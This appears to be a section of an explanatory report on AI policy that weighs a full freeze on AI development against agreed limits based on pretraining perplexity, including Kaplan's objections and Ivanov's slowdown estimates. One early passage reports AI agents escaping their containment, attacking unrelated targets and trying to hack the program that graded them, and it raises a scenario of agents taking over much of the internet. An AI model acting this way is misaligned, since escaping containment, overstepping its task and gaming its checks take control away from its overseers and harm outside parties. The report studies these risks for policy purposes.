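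Biology models carry their own danger, since someone could use one to design a virus. Millidge thinks existing laws and institutions could manage this danger as they manage other dangerous knowledge. His view is less reassuring if a biology model really is 10 to 100 times as capable as today's.

### Dangers during and after a freeze

A freeze would leave the world with AI that has already caused serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its work on frontier models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that a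 more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

A freeze would stop agents from getting more capable through training, but better software and cheaper queries would still help criminals as well as scientists. Developers usually replace a model before anyone has spent years exploring what it can do, so nobody knows how dangerous today's models could become in skilled hands. One of the drawbacks Bostrom lists for a pause is that it would expose people to existing AI for longer, without the more advanced AI that might protect them.

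A freeze might favour defenders against cyberattacks. If models stop improving, a company can use the best one to find and fix flaws in its own software, knowing that attackers won't have a better model next month. People's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed as easily. As AI tools spread, they will help more biologists, but more people will also be able to misuse them.

#### A rapid catch-up

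Progress could also be unusually fast after a freeze ends. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may then leap ahead suddenly, without the chance to learn from the weaker models they skipped. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, the first model trained after a five-year freeze could use 32 times as much as the last one trained before it.

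A rapid catch-up would reduce the loss to science from the freeze, because researchers would soon have the tools they had missed. It would also remove much of the safety benefit, unless people had used the five years to learn how to control stronger models. Governments could reduce this problem by limiting chip purchases during the freeze or raising the limit in small steps afterwards. The freeze itself might also make the catch-up smaller, since investors would probably build fewer data centres.

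The opposite danger is that a pause never ends. Bostrom suggests this could happen to a temporary ban because each generation of leaders has reasons to wait a little longer. The world would then lose everything advanced AI could have brought, and the relevant figure would be closer to Bostrom's 97% than to 3.7 points.

### Proposals for agreed limits

In late 2026 the leading companies began to discuss limits that would slow AI without freezing it. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather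 never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores even though they could help competitors.

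#### Kaplan's response

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that pretraining loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises the drawbacks.

First, loss doesn't reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

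Second, companies could cheat easily by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Flawed practice problems in reinforcement learning seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit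 rose.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as one of several measures, alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reach a similar view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think a limit on perplexity would be good but worse than other ways of slowing AI, and that it could form part of a wider set of rules.

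#### What a partial slowdown would cost science

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress, using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on a standard index, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. So if companies could no longer lower perplexity, AI would still improve about half as fast as now (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit made them put more effort into other kinds of training.

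The earlier growth example gives a rough idea of how much this would hold back research. The table assumes that AI's contribution to research grows by 10% a year without a limit, by 5% with one, and not at all in a freeze.

| Years | Progress forgone under a limit that halves AI's pace | Progress forgone in a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 6.2 years |

In both periods, the limit reduces research progress by a little over half as much as a freeze does. Whether the limit is the better choice depends on how much of the freeze's safety benefit it keeps. If researchers need a fixed amount of time with models at each level of ability, halving the pace gives them twice as long at every level. If they need several years before models reach some critical level that is only a year away, halving the pace gives them just one extra year.
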